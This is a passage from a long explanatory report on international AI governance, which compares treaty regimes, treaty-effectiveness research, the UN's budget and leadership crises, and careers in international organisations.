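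The last objection is that an agency strong enough to stop dangerous AI could itself be dangerous. It might know where every advanced chip is and be able to switch many of them off. Governments could use its monitoring of researchers to target dissidents. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

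Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with almost no public oversight. They would limit the danger by defining the agency's powers narrowly and having several countries share control of it. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but for anyone who doubts that it is coming, the plan's surveillance is a certain drawback with only a speculative benefit.

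Certification would concentrate the least power. The international body would normally judge a country's laws and regulators, and would not need to hold the companies' secrets. But it would have to rely on national regulators to report honestly on companies that their governments want to succeed.

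## What makes these regimes work and what holds the UN back

The table compares nine regimes, meaning sets of international rules and the bodies that run them. The years run from the first talks between governments to the date binding rules took effect. For climate, that date is 2005, when the Kyoto Protocol entered into force.

| Case | Goal | Main levers | Verification | Penalty for staying out | Strongest states | Years to binding rules | Result |
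|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Stop their spread | Treaty, inspection, technical help | IAEA inspectors | Harder to buy reactors and fuel | Both superpowers in favour by 1968 | 24 | Nine nuclear states |
| Chemical weapons | Eliminate them | Treaty, inspection | OPCW inspectors | Loss of trade in some chemicals | United States and Russia in favour | 29 | Declared stocks gone, some use since |
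| Biological weapons | Eliminate them | Treaty | None | None | In favour of the ban, but the United States rejected checks in 2001 | 7 | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| Ozone | Phase out harmful chemicals | Treaty, assessment, fund | Governments' own figures, compared with air samples | Loss of trade in those chemicals | United States in favour | 7 | 99.5% phased out |
| Climate | Limit warming | Treaty, assessment | Governments' own reports | None | United States in and out | 14 | Emissions over 50% above 1990 |
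| Civil aviation | Safe flights across borders | Treaty, standards | ICAO audits of governments | Loss of international flights | In favour | 3 | Risk of death down 39-fold |
| Internet addresses | One working network | Convening | None | Loss of connection | United States against UN control | None | Works, outside the UN |
| Autonomous weapons | Limit their use | Convening | None | None | United States and Russia against a treaty | None after 13 | Draft text due in 2028 |
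| AI | Assess it and agree on principles | Assessment, convening, soft law | None | None | United States against, China in favour | None worldwide after 3 | A yearly report and meeting |

### What the successes have in common

None of these regimes has succeeded against American opposition. The United States pushed for the ozone treaty and hosted the aviation conference. It also wanted the nuclear and chemical treaties, as did Moscow. The internet's address system also stayed outside intergovernmental control, as Washington wanted. But the support of the strongest states is not enough, since the Soviet Union helped write the ban on biological weapons and broke it within a few years.

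Countries that stay out of the regimes for aviation, ozone, nuclear energy and chemicals face heavy penalties, and governments have also achieved most in these four areas. The least known penalty is in chemicals, where treaty members may not trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. American companies therefore stood to lose exports if the Senate refused to ratify. The overlap between penalties and success does not prove that one causes the other, because only countries with large markets can impose such penalties, and they usually do so when they already want the treaty to work.

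Verification matches the treaties' results less closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal duties with inspections. Yet the ozone treaty has no factory inspectors and has come closer to its goal than either. A likely reason is that a treaty needs more checking when its members have more to gain by cheating. A factory that secretly makes CFC-11 saves some money on foam, while a government that secretly builds a nuclear bomb may change its position in the world.

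The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow suggest that even bitter rivals can accept such checks, although the two governments ran these themselves rather than through an international organisation. Under START I, which limited long-range weapons, each side inspected the other's sites at short notice and watched them by satellite. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) describes how inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold an item the treaty limited. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines the three agreements with the most extensive checks and finds only one accusation of a secret and serious violation, an American complaint about a Russian missile. It cautions that neither side seems to have attempted the worst possible violation, so the checks are partly untested.

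How quickly governments negotiate a treaty is a poor guide to how good it is. They finished the biological weapons treaty quickly partly because they left out inspections, and then spent decades trying to add them. The chemical weapons treaty took four times as long and set up an inspectorate.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Nine famous cases are a small and selective sample. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using methods that medical researchers developed to pool clinical trials. Team member Mathieu Poirier explained the numbers in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, but only about 82 gave enough detail to pool. The analysis covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

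The team converted the results to a common statistical scale so that they could compare changes in child labour with changes in pollution. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. It found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. Child labour, for example, rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, but fell in those that joined the main post-war trade agreement.

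Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice that seemed to help. Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility that a court, committee or other authority will impose a specific penalty. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This finding counts against the Paris Agreement, which relies on governments comparing each other's reports. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because a government that breaks them can expect its trading partners to retaliate anyway.

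Smaller negotiations also produced better results. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that a text gets weaker as more countries have to accept it. Treaties from economic bodies such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. But economic bodies mostly negotiate about trade, and UN agencies about human rights and the environment, so the difference may be due to subject matter. The Montreal Protocol came out of a UN agency and worked, although Mostafa Tolba settled much of it with a few heads of delegation.

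The studies found larger effects soon after countries signed a treaty than after it took legal force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and constant contact between officials, may change what governments do. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are about to change their policy anyway.

The main difficulty with all such research is that countries choose which treaties to join. Suppose that before a treaty existed, its future members were already cutting a pollutant by 3% a year and other countries by 1%. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would suggest that the treaty added two percentage points a year, even if it changed nothing. The same error can make a treaty look harmful. Several studies found more abuses in countries that had joined human rights treaties. According to Washington Monthly, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu estimated what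 governments wanted with a method used to place American legislators on a political scale. He argued that the finding probably reflects which states sign rather than the treaties' effects.

Finance treaties have the same selection problem. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that made this promise tended to keep it. Jana von Stein replied that the countries that accepted the article were those already likely to comply. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins agreed that selection was a real problem, but argued that a treaty can attract willing countries and also make it harder for them to change their minds later.

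Better methods have changed researchers' conclusions about some treaties. Earlier studies found that the 1985 Helsinki protocol on sulphur dioxide had no effect and that a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides had only a small one. A newer analysis from the London School of Economics concludes that these two protocols, and a third on volatile organic compounds, directly led to sizeable emission cuts. None of the three penalises countries for staying out, so this result counts against the idea that only treaties with penalties work. Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol range from a reduction of several per cent in members' emissions to no distinguishable effect.

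Researchers also disagree about what "effective" means. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of twenty years of work, some scholars call a treaty effective only if it solved the problem, while others count any change in policy or behaviour. The Paris Agreement has not solved climate change, so it fails the first test, but it may pass the second. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, add that these judgements are political because a treaty's members use them to learn and to hold each other to account.

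The review also describes a distinction between "benign" problems, on which governments want much the same thing, and "malign" ones, on which they do not. Some scholars call ozone a benign problem for the European Community, though this is easier to say in retrospect. In early 1987 the Community would accept little more than a freeze on CFCs.

The 2022 synthesis therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties may simply be "insufficiently studied". The best treaties are also hard to study in this way, since every country joined the Montreal Protocol and researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The study did not cover security treaties between two countries, such as START. The finding on enforcement fits the table but has the same weakness, because governments accept penalties most readily for promises they already mean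 to keep.

### Unpaid dues and abolished posts

The UN has less money and fewer staff than it had a year ago. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for the 2026 regular budget, which funds the secretariat's work but not peacekeeping. That is about 7% less than the year before. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (Navarro, 2026) reports that about 2,900 posts were cut on 1 January, while Guterres gave a figure of 3,116 in October. Guterres has proposed $3.3 billion for 2027. *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (Global Issues, 2026) puts the cut at $40.8 million, or 1.2%, but the rounded totals suggest a larger one, so the two budgets may not cover quite the same things.

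A smaller budget does not help if members don't pay their share. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid dues. Total arrears, including peacekeeping and two tribunals, were above $6.5 billion by mid-2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). UN officials attribute about 95% of the regular budget's arrears to the United States. The United States paid $827 million in September 2026 but still owed roughly $4.2 billion, more than half of it for peacekeeping. China owed $429 million in April but has since paid its regular dues in full.

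In autumn 2025 the secretariat borrowed about $607 million from internal reserves, including money left over from closed tribunals, partly to pay salaries. It still nearly ran out of cash that December.

An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to deduct any unspent part of its budget from members' next bills, even if it had never received the money. The countries that caused the shortage got this discount too. Suppose the Assembly approves a budget of $100 million and members pay only $80 million. The secretariat can spend only $80 million, so the books show $20 million unspent. The next year, the UN needs another $100 million but can bill members for only $80 million. If they again leave a fifth unpaid, it receives $64 million.

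On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule on unspent funds for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns them only when it has the cash. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million in January 2027, about 13% of a year's regular budget. In Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the UN to a damaged boat that can now reach the coast but is not strong enough to keep sailing. He said the real remedy was for every member to pay in full.

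Under the Charter, a member that doesn't pay its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly but not in the Security Council, so a permanent member keeps its veto whatever it owes.

### The American case for a smaller UN

American officials say that the UN does too much and does it badly. In IANS's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026), Luke Ortega of the State Department said that the UN should concentrate on peace, prosperity and respect for national sovereignty. He described a move to cut the budget by more than $1 billion and said that 4,000 positions could be cut. He put the savings so far at over $260 million a year but gave no breakdown. The American mission to the UN claims savings of $570 million from the 2026 budget alone.

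Even critics of Washington's arrears accept part of this. Navarro, a financial controller, agrees that many UN mandates overlap and that a leaner organisation is a reasonable goal. But he argues that nobody can judge the UN's efficiency when its spending depends on whether the money arrives. He adds that the United States could name the spending it objects to and negotiate, instead of leaving the bill unpaid.

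Ortega also objected on democratic grounds to international bodies imposing costs on the public when no elected official had made the decision, and gave a shipping proposal at the International Maritime Organization as an example. This argument has some force where a rule binds every state that does not object in time, as many of ICAO's standards do, but much less against a scientific panel that can only publish reports.

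American withdrawals show which organisations Washington thinks it can do without. A January 2026 order to leave 66 bodies included the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The United States has also left the WHO and the Paris Agreement and is about to leave UNESCO. It remains in ICAO, the ITU and the IAEA. American airlines could lose foreign routes if the country left ICAO, whereas leaving the IPCC does not shut American companies out of any market. Officials have also said they want more influence in bodies that set technical standards, where the United States competes with China.

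### Choosing the next Secretary-General

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. Its members hold secret straw polls in which they "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate or express no opinion. Permanent members use red ballots, so everyone can see how many potential vetoes a candidate faces but not which members might cast them. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto to win the Council's recommendation (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026).

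The tenth poll, on 30 November, again produced no winner. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the results for four of the eight candidates.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica, head of the UN's trade and development agency | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates, diplomat | 8 | 5 | 1 |
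| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana, UN ambassador | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina, head of the IAEA | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has more than enough votes but faces two possible vetoes. Nusseibeh is one vote short and faces one possible veto, down from three on 20 November. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, who has followed the UN for many years, had expected a deal before Christmas but now thinks a vacancy is becoming more likely each day.

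The deadlock continued on 5 December, when Guterres told an interviewer in Doha that divisions between the great powers had left the Council "paralysed". Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026) also quotes his view that the next Secretary-General must be independent of powerful countries. The selection procedure makes this difficult, since a candidate who has offended any of the five permanent members is unlikely to get the job.

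The Charter does not state what happens if the Council fails to agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Officials are considering an acting head or an extension of Guterres's term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). The General Assembly granted such an extension in 1950, adding three years to the term of the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, after the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for him. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with Lie, and he resigned before the extension ended. A caretaker in 2027 might also struggle to persuade governments to agree on anything new, including the AI framework Guterres asked for in Bridgetown.

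### Rivalry, money, procedure or expertise

People who follow the UN usually blame its weakness on great-power rivalry, lack of money, slow procedure or too little technical expertise.

Lack of money does more to explain why organisations fail to carry out decisions than why governments fail to reach them. Unpaid dues stopped the first meeting of the expert group on autonomous weapons in 2017 and may stop the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria. But even if every member paid, delegates in Geneva would still disagree about a treaty on autonomous weapons. The biological weapons treaty has a tiny staff because its members never agreed to inspectors. Most of the UN's current shortage of money also results from one rich country's choice, so it is partly caused by a political dispute.

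Slow procedure does more harm once governments broadly agree. The Montreal Protocol's parties could speed up the end of CFCs by a two-thirds vote, whereas climate conferences have no such rule. Yet requiring consensus did not prevent the ban on blinding lasers, which governments adopted a month after the Pentagon changed its policy. A majority vote also does not win over the countries that object. The General Assembly adopted the nuclear test-ban treaty by a large majority in 1996, but the treaty is still not in force. Delay may do more harm with AI, which can change a great deal in the two years that ICAO usually needs for a new standard.

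A lack of expertise has rarely held the UN back, because it can usually draw on outside experts. Air traffic controllers help to write ICAO's standards, industry engineers advise the ozone negotiators, and more than 2,600 people applied to join the AI panel. The IAEA's chemists caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but governments then could not agree on how to respond. AI could be an exception, because the companies hold most of the evidence about their models, and experts cannot assess a model if its owner will not let them test it.

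The cases give most support to great-power politics as an explanation, but rivalry seems to matter less than whether a government that can block a rule expects to lose by it. In 1968 the United States was at war with North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming, yet the two superpowers completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. In 2001 the United States faced no comparable rival, and it rejected both the Kyoto Protocol and the plan for checks on biological laboratories.

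This would also explain why the UN's record can vary so much within a single month. In November 2026 the Security Council could not choose a Secretary-General, and Russia and the United States kept the word "negotiate" out of the mandate on autonomous weapons. That same month, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which include all five permanent members, agreed on a $695 million budget for the Protocol's fund.

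## Careers in international organisations

International organisations still hire people who understand technology, despite the UN's staff cuts at the start of 2026. Most of them write, organise meetings and explain technical subjects to diplomats. Few build or test anything, and the main exceptions are inspectors and the laboratory and data analysts who support them.

### What the staff do

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which opened in January 2025, advises the UN's leaders and helps governments carry out the Global Digital Compact. The United Nations' *Programme Management Officer* (2025), a vacancy notice for New York, describes a typical policy job at the office. The officer would research subjects such as AI governance, draft speeches and background papers, deal with governments and companies, propose agenda topics for meetings, and identify participants. Applicants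 needed a master's degree and five years' experience, at least two of them in digital policy or a similar field. The contract was for nine months.

The same office wanted someone to run a team in Valencia, Spain, that brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss AI. The United Nations' *Programme Management Officer (Head of the AI Governance for Humanity Lab)* (2025) required seven years of management or administrative experience but listed experience in AI governance as only "desirable".

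In early 2026, the OPCW advertised for a *Senior Science Policy Officer (AI, Data Sciences and Knowledge Management) (P-4)* in The Hague. The officer would follow developments in AI, advise colleagues across the organisation and help them use data tools. Applicants needed a master's degree in science or engineering, seven years' experience, and practice in applying machine learning to large datasets.

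Inspectors come from industry and laboratories. In an older notice, the OPCW sought a chemist with five years' experience after a master's degree who could work in a sealed protective suit in dangerous places. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)*, new inspectors trained for six months from March 2026 and could then work from Vienna, Tokyo or Toronto. The IAEA also needs people who rarely visit nuclear plants. In May 2026 Italy's Permanent Mission in Vienna listed safeguards openings for a statistician, a software engineer and a specialist in the mass spectrometers that analyse uranium particles.

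Staff of the UN's disarmament office run the meetings on biological and autonomous weapons and organise the documents. Researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, write studies for the delegates. ITU and ICAO officials act as secretaries to the expert groups that draft standards. OECD and UNESCO analysts compare national policies and help governments apply the organisations' recommendations. A few UN staff support the scientific panel on AI, whose members work part-time and without pay.

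### Grades, pay and contracts

The UN secretariat and many other organisations use the same grades for professional staff. Someone with only a bachelor's degree usually needs two more years of experience than the table shows. The pay figures are estimates from the AI specialist's notice and two OPCW notices from 2026, *Inspector (P-3)* and *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*.

| Grade | Usual experience with a master's degree | Typical job | Monthly pay at the OPCW |
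|---|---|---|---|
| P-2 | Two years, or none after the UN's entrance exam | Associate officer | |
| P-3 | Five years | Officer or inspector | $8,727 |
| P-4 | Seven years | Senior specialist | $10,587 |
| P-5 | Ten years | Head of a section | |
| D-1 | Fifteen years | Head of a service | |
| D-2 | More than fifteen years | Head of a division | $15,952 |

Pay depends on where a person works as well as on the grade. Organisations in the UN's common pay system add a "post adjustment" to the base salary, using a multiplier that reflects the local cost of living:

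monthly pay = base salary × (1 + multiplier ÷ 100)

An official with a base salary of $6,000 would earn $9,600 in a city with a multiplier of 60 and $7,800 in one with a multiplier of 30. Staff with children or a dependent spouse get more. Most countries do not tax these salaries. The United States taxes its citizens on them, but the UN reimburses the tax.

Job security varies more than pay. The UN secretariat has temporary contracts of up to 364 days, fixed-term contracts of one to five years, and continuing contracts with no end date. At the IAEA, a first contract is often for three years, as in its *Nuclear Safety Officer(P4)*. The OPCW offers two years at first and does not let professional staff stay longer than seven. This limit brings in people with recent laboratory experience, but it also makes inspectors leave when they know the work best.

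### Ways in

| Way in | Who can use it | Usual length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship | Students and recent graduates | Two to six months | Often none |
| UN Volunteers | Ages 18 to 26 for youth posts, or 27 and over with three years' experience for specialist posts | A few months to four years | Living allowance |
| Young Professionals Programme | People aged 32 or younger from listed countries | Two years at first | Regular salary |
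| Junior Professional Officer | Mostly citizens of the country that pays | Two years, often with a third | Regular salary |
| Consultancy | People with a skill the organisation lacks | Weeks to about a year | Fee |
| Secondment | Officials and specialists on loan | One to several years | Often from the home government |
| Direct application | Usually people with five or more years' experience | Depends on the contract | Regular salary |

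The UN secretariat does not normally pay its interns, so many people cannot afford to work for it in New York or Geneva. *UNIDIR Graduate Professional Programme 2026 in Geneva* (Isaac O, 2026) reported that UNIDIR was offering $1,500 a month for a graduate post in Geneva, but rent there could take most of that. Home-based internships are cheaper for the intern. In August, the UN Development Programme advertised one on early warning of disasters (Kamuri, 2026, *UNDP Early Warning & Preparedness Internship 2026*).

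The Young Professionals Programme is the UN secretariat's entrance exam for P-2 jobs. Candidates need a bachelor's degree and fluent English or French, but no work experience. They must also come from a country with too few nationals in the secretariat, or none. This restriction matters because the secretariat fills most of its core P-2 posts through the exam.

A formula determines how many staff a country should have. The UN takes the posts that count towards geographical balance and shares out 40% of them equally, 55% by countries' dues and 5% by population:

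target = posts × (0.40 ÷ 193 + 0.55 × share of dues + 0.05 × share of world population)

Suppose 3,600 posts count towards national targets. Japan, with about 7% of the dues and 1.5% of the world's people, would have a target of 149. India has about twelve times as many people but pays only about 1.1% of the dues, so its target would be 62. The UN allows a margin of 15% either side of the target for a country of this size, and nationals of countries below that range can usually sit the exam.

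Rich countries can therefore count as under-represented. *UN Young Professionals Programme 2025-26* (Center for Intercultural Dialogue, 2025) lists 47 countries for 2025, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan. Britain, France, Italy, Canada and India are not on the list. The formula uses the dues a country owes, whether or not it has paid them, so Americans could apply despite their government's arrears. The list changes every year. Mathrubhumi (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported in October that Indians were again unable to apply, while Walla (2026), an Israeli news site, told its readers in November that they could.

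The exam subjects change from year to year. They included statistics and data science in the United Nations' *2021-22 Young Professionals Programme (YPP)* and information systems in its *2023 Young Professionals Programme (YPP)* (2023). The 2024 exam covered political affairs and human rights, human resources, and finance, while the 2025 exam covered only communications.

Candidates who pass the exam go onto a roster for up to three years, and some never get an offer. Those who are hired can receive a continuing contract after two years, according to NDTV's *Dreaming Of A UN Career?* (2025).

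Junior Professional Officers (JPOs) do similar work, but their own governments pay for them. Germany requires applicants to have a master's degree and two years' work experience, and to be no older than 32. Its 2026 offers included a post in the UN's digital technology office, described in BFIO's *JPO in Programme Management (Digital Cooperation & Technology), ODET* (2026), and another in the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum. Italy had 47 posts, according to the *Info Note JPO Programme 2026* (2026), and reserved two of them for candidates from developing countries.

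Many JPOs stay on. Japan has sent more than 2,000 since 1974, and Japan's *Diplomatic Bluebook 2026* reports that about 70% now continue to work for international organisations afterwards. About half of the 979 Japanese professionals in UN bodies at the end of 2024 had started as JPOs. These figures are high partly because Japan selects only people who intend to make a career in such organisations. JPOs also have two years to meet managers and hear about vacancies, unlike outside applicants. The scheme therefore favours citizens of countries that can afford it.

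A government can also lend an official or pay for a specialist. The IAEA calls these people "cost-free experts" and uses them in its safeguards department. The UN secretariat has been more cautious since 1997, when the General Assembly told it to phase out most staff whom governments provided free. Developing countries had complained that officers on loan from rich countries filled much of the peacekeeping department. Governments of developing countries can also nominate candidates for an IAEA traineeship that prepares them to become nuclear inspectors at home or in Vienna (*2027 Safeguards Traineeship Programme*, 2026).

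Consultants can start sooner than staff, but they have little security and usually no UN pension. *United Nations Youth Affairs Contractor 2026* (Chishti, 2026) describes a contract in New York to help organise the first UN Youth Townhall. Some fellowships are for much more senior people. UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, required ten years' experience for its *Senior Fellow (Artificial Intelligence Expert)* position.

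### Hiring after the cuts

The main entry schemes have continued despite the staff cuts. The Young Professionals Programme took applications in autumn 2026, and Germany, Italy and Japan still send Junior Professional Officers (JPOs). In July a UN official in Geneva said that no further job cuts were planned for the time being, according to Swissinfo's *Pressure eased on UN layoffs, official says in Geneva* (2026).

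Getting in has still become harder. The secretariat held exams in three subjects in 2024 and one in 2025, which suggests that it expected to hire fewer beginners, though the number of subjects varied before the cuts. Staff who lose their posts also have priority for suitable vacancies elsewhere in the secretariat. The digital office warned in both of its notices that the competition might be open only to internal candidates. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December, so a new recruit there would have reason to ask whether the money for the post is safe.

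Acceptance rates are hard to find. The UN uses work experience as an extra filter for the exam when the number of applicants from one country exceeds a threshold, which rose from 60 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, according to Opportunities for Youth (2025). The acceptance rate for the AI panel, which is open only to established experts, was about 1.5%.

### Working outside the secretariat

Secretariat staff can draft a text, but diplomats negotiate it. Most diplomats are career officials who joined their foreign ministry through a national exam and then moved to a permanent mission, the equivalent of an embassy to the UN. A large country may have several diplomats in Geneva who work only on disarmament, while a small mission may have one who also covers health, trade and human rights. Diplomats usually move to another subject or city after three or four years, so a person who cares only about AI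 may do better as a specialist in a technology or defence ministry that sends experts to the talks.

Small countries sometimes give their diplomats more freedom, since nobody in the capital has time to write detailed instructions. In November 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed in the General Assembly that the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind. His speech helped start the negotiations that produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. The treaty includes the principle, but Pardo was disappointed that it let coastal states claim such large areas of the sea.

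Non-profits can supply the expertise that small delegations lack. In the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, lawyers from a London organisation later called FIELD advised the small island states. Delegates read Reaching Critical Will's reports on disarmament meetings, and the Simon Institute in Geneva works on how the UN governs AI. These organisations can criticise governments openly, which UN officials can't. But they have no right to speak in closed negotiations, and most depend on a few donors.

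Some jobs lie between research and diplomacy. IPIE's *Scientific Collaboration Officer* was a remote consultancy of 9 to 12 months at the International Panel on the Information Environment, an independent scientific body based in Zurich. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a six-month fellowship in Geneva on how technologies such as AI could help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The fellowship paid 5,500 Swiss francs a month and was open only to people from the global South.

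Researchers and engineers can also take part without leaving their jobs, through ICAO's expert panels, the ITU's technical groups or the IETF's mailing lists. The IPCC's author teams often have a "chapter scientist", usually an early-career researcher, who checks references and helps manage the draft. Most of this work is unpaid, so it suits people whose employers will give them the time.

### Two applicants

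Suppose a 28-year-old machine-learning engineer has a bachelor's degree in computer science and five years' experience. The OPCW's AI post would require nine years' experience from someone without a master's degree, so the engineer is four years short. With a master's, the gap would be two years. The policy job in New York is no easier to get, because the engineer has never worked on digital policy.

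The engineer's chances are better at the IAEA. Its *Safeguards Technology Expert (Open Source)* job, a P-3 post that closed in July 2026, required a bachelor's degree and five years' experience. In safeguards work, "open source" usually means public information, such as scientific papers and trade records, so experience of sorting large amounts of text could be useful. The P-2 software job that the Italian mission listed would also have been a realistic target.

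An engineer's options in the UN entrance exam depend on nationality and the year. In 2023, an eligible engineer could take the information systems exam. In 2025, the UN accepted computing degrees but tested all candidates on communications. A German engineer with a master's degree could consider the Junior Professional Officer (JPO) post in the digital technology office. Engineering is an accepted subject, but applicants need two years' experience in international relations, public diplomacy or public relations.

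For this engineer, a national AI safety institute may be a better first employer than the UN. The work is closer to machine learning, and Britain's institute has provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. A few years there would give the engineer the policy experience that UN job notices ask for. The engineer would probably earn far less in any of these jobs than at a leading AI company.

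The second applicant is a 23-year-old Italian who has just finished a bachelor's degree in politics. Italy was not on the 2025 exam list, and the graduate has too little experience to apply directly at P-3. The remaining options are internships, the youth posts in UN Volunteers, UNIDIR's graduate scheme and junior jobs in non-profits. The graduate should apply for a UN internship soon, because the secretariat accepts graduates only within about a year of finishing their degree.

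The JPO scheme is the most promising route for later. After two years on a master's degree and two more in a relevant job, the graduate could apply at 27. In 2026 Italy's JPO posts included a policy analyst at the OECD and a political affairs officer at the OPCW, according to Italy's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Italian diplomatic service is another possibility and could take the graduate into the negotiations themselves.

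An Indian with the same degree would have fewer options, because the 2026 exam is closed to Indians and few donor governments pay for JPOs from other countries. India's own foreign service, or a fellowship for candidates from the global South, might be easier to get into than the secretariat.

### How much one person can influence

Even the vacancy notices describe some influence. A P-3 official can suggest what a meeting should discuss and which experts governments will hear. The official may also write the background paper, which busy delegates may rely on. A definition in such a paper can last, as the OECD's definition of AI has in EU law. Officials can also affect appointments. The General Assembly voted on the AI panel as a whole, so the important choices came earlier, when the UN sorted through the applications.

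Research on the influence of international officials has mostly looked at whole secretariats, and the best-known individuals led one, as Mostafa Tolba did during the ozone talks. A new official at the junior P-2 grade has far less access than the head of a secretariat. Historians also remember the officials and ambassadors whose ideas succeeded, which makes influence look more common than it is.

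Governments' decisions limit what any official can do. In November 2026, good drafting by the secretariat could not have kept the word "negotiate" in the mandate on autonomous weapons once Russia objected to it. Several managers also review an official's drafts and may remove whatever a powerful member would dislike. Staff cannot campaign publicly against a government's position, even when they think it is dangerous.

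Promotion is slow because UN staff generally have to compete for a vacancy at the next grade. Someone who starts at P-2 may need ten years or more to reach P-4. Short contracts limit staff's influence on technology more than slow promotion does. The experts on autonomous weapons needed three years to agree on the elements of a text, so a person with a nine-month contract would have seen only a small part of the process.

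How much difference someone makes in a job also depends on who would otherwise have got it. If 50 capable politics graduates apply for a policy post, the organisation loses little by choosing the second-best. A good machine-learning engineer may be harder to replace at an organisation like the OPCW, where few colleagues could notice that a proposed AI tool does not work. Technical people therefore have a reason to consider such jobs, if managers listen to them.

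80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers with a large social impact, has reviewed this path in *Program manager in international organisations*. The review is undated, but its figures come from 2012, and it covers aid and development more than technology. 80,000 Hours rates the career "sometimes recommended", for people whom it suits better than the careers it mainly recommends. It considers the review exploratory and is "highly uncertain" about how much influence to expect.

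One argument for working in these organisations is the amount of money they manage. World Bank funding of $41.8 billion over five years, divided among roughly 7,000 staff, comes to about $1.2 million per person per year. Even a small improvement in how an official spends that much could do considerable good. But the average overstates what most employees control, because senior managers and member governments make the large decisions. It is also a poor measure for someone who works on AI rules or weapons inspections, where the budget is small and the main product is a text or a finding.

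80,000 Hours recommends trying an internship first, since most paid positions require several years of experience. This is sensible for a student who can afford it, but a mid-career engineer could learn much the same by joining a standards group or offering to advise a national delegation.
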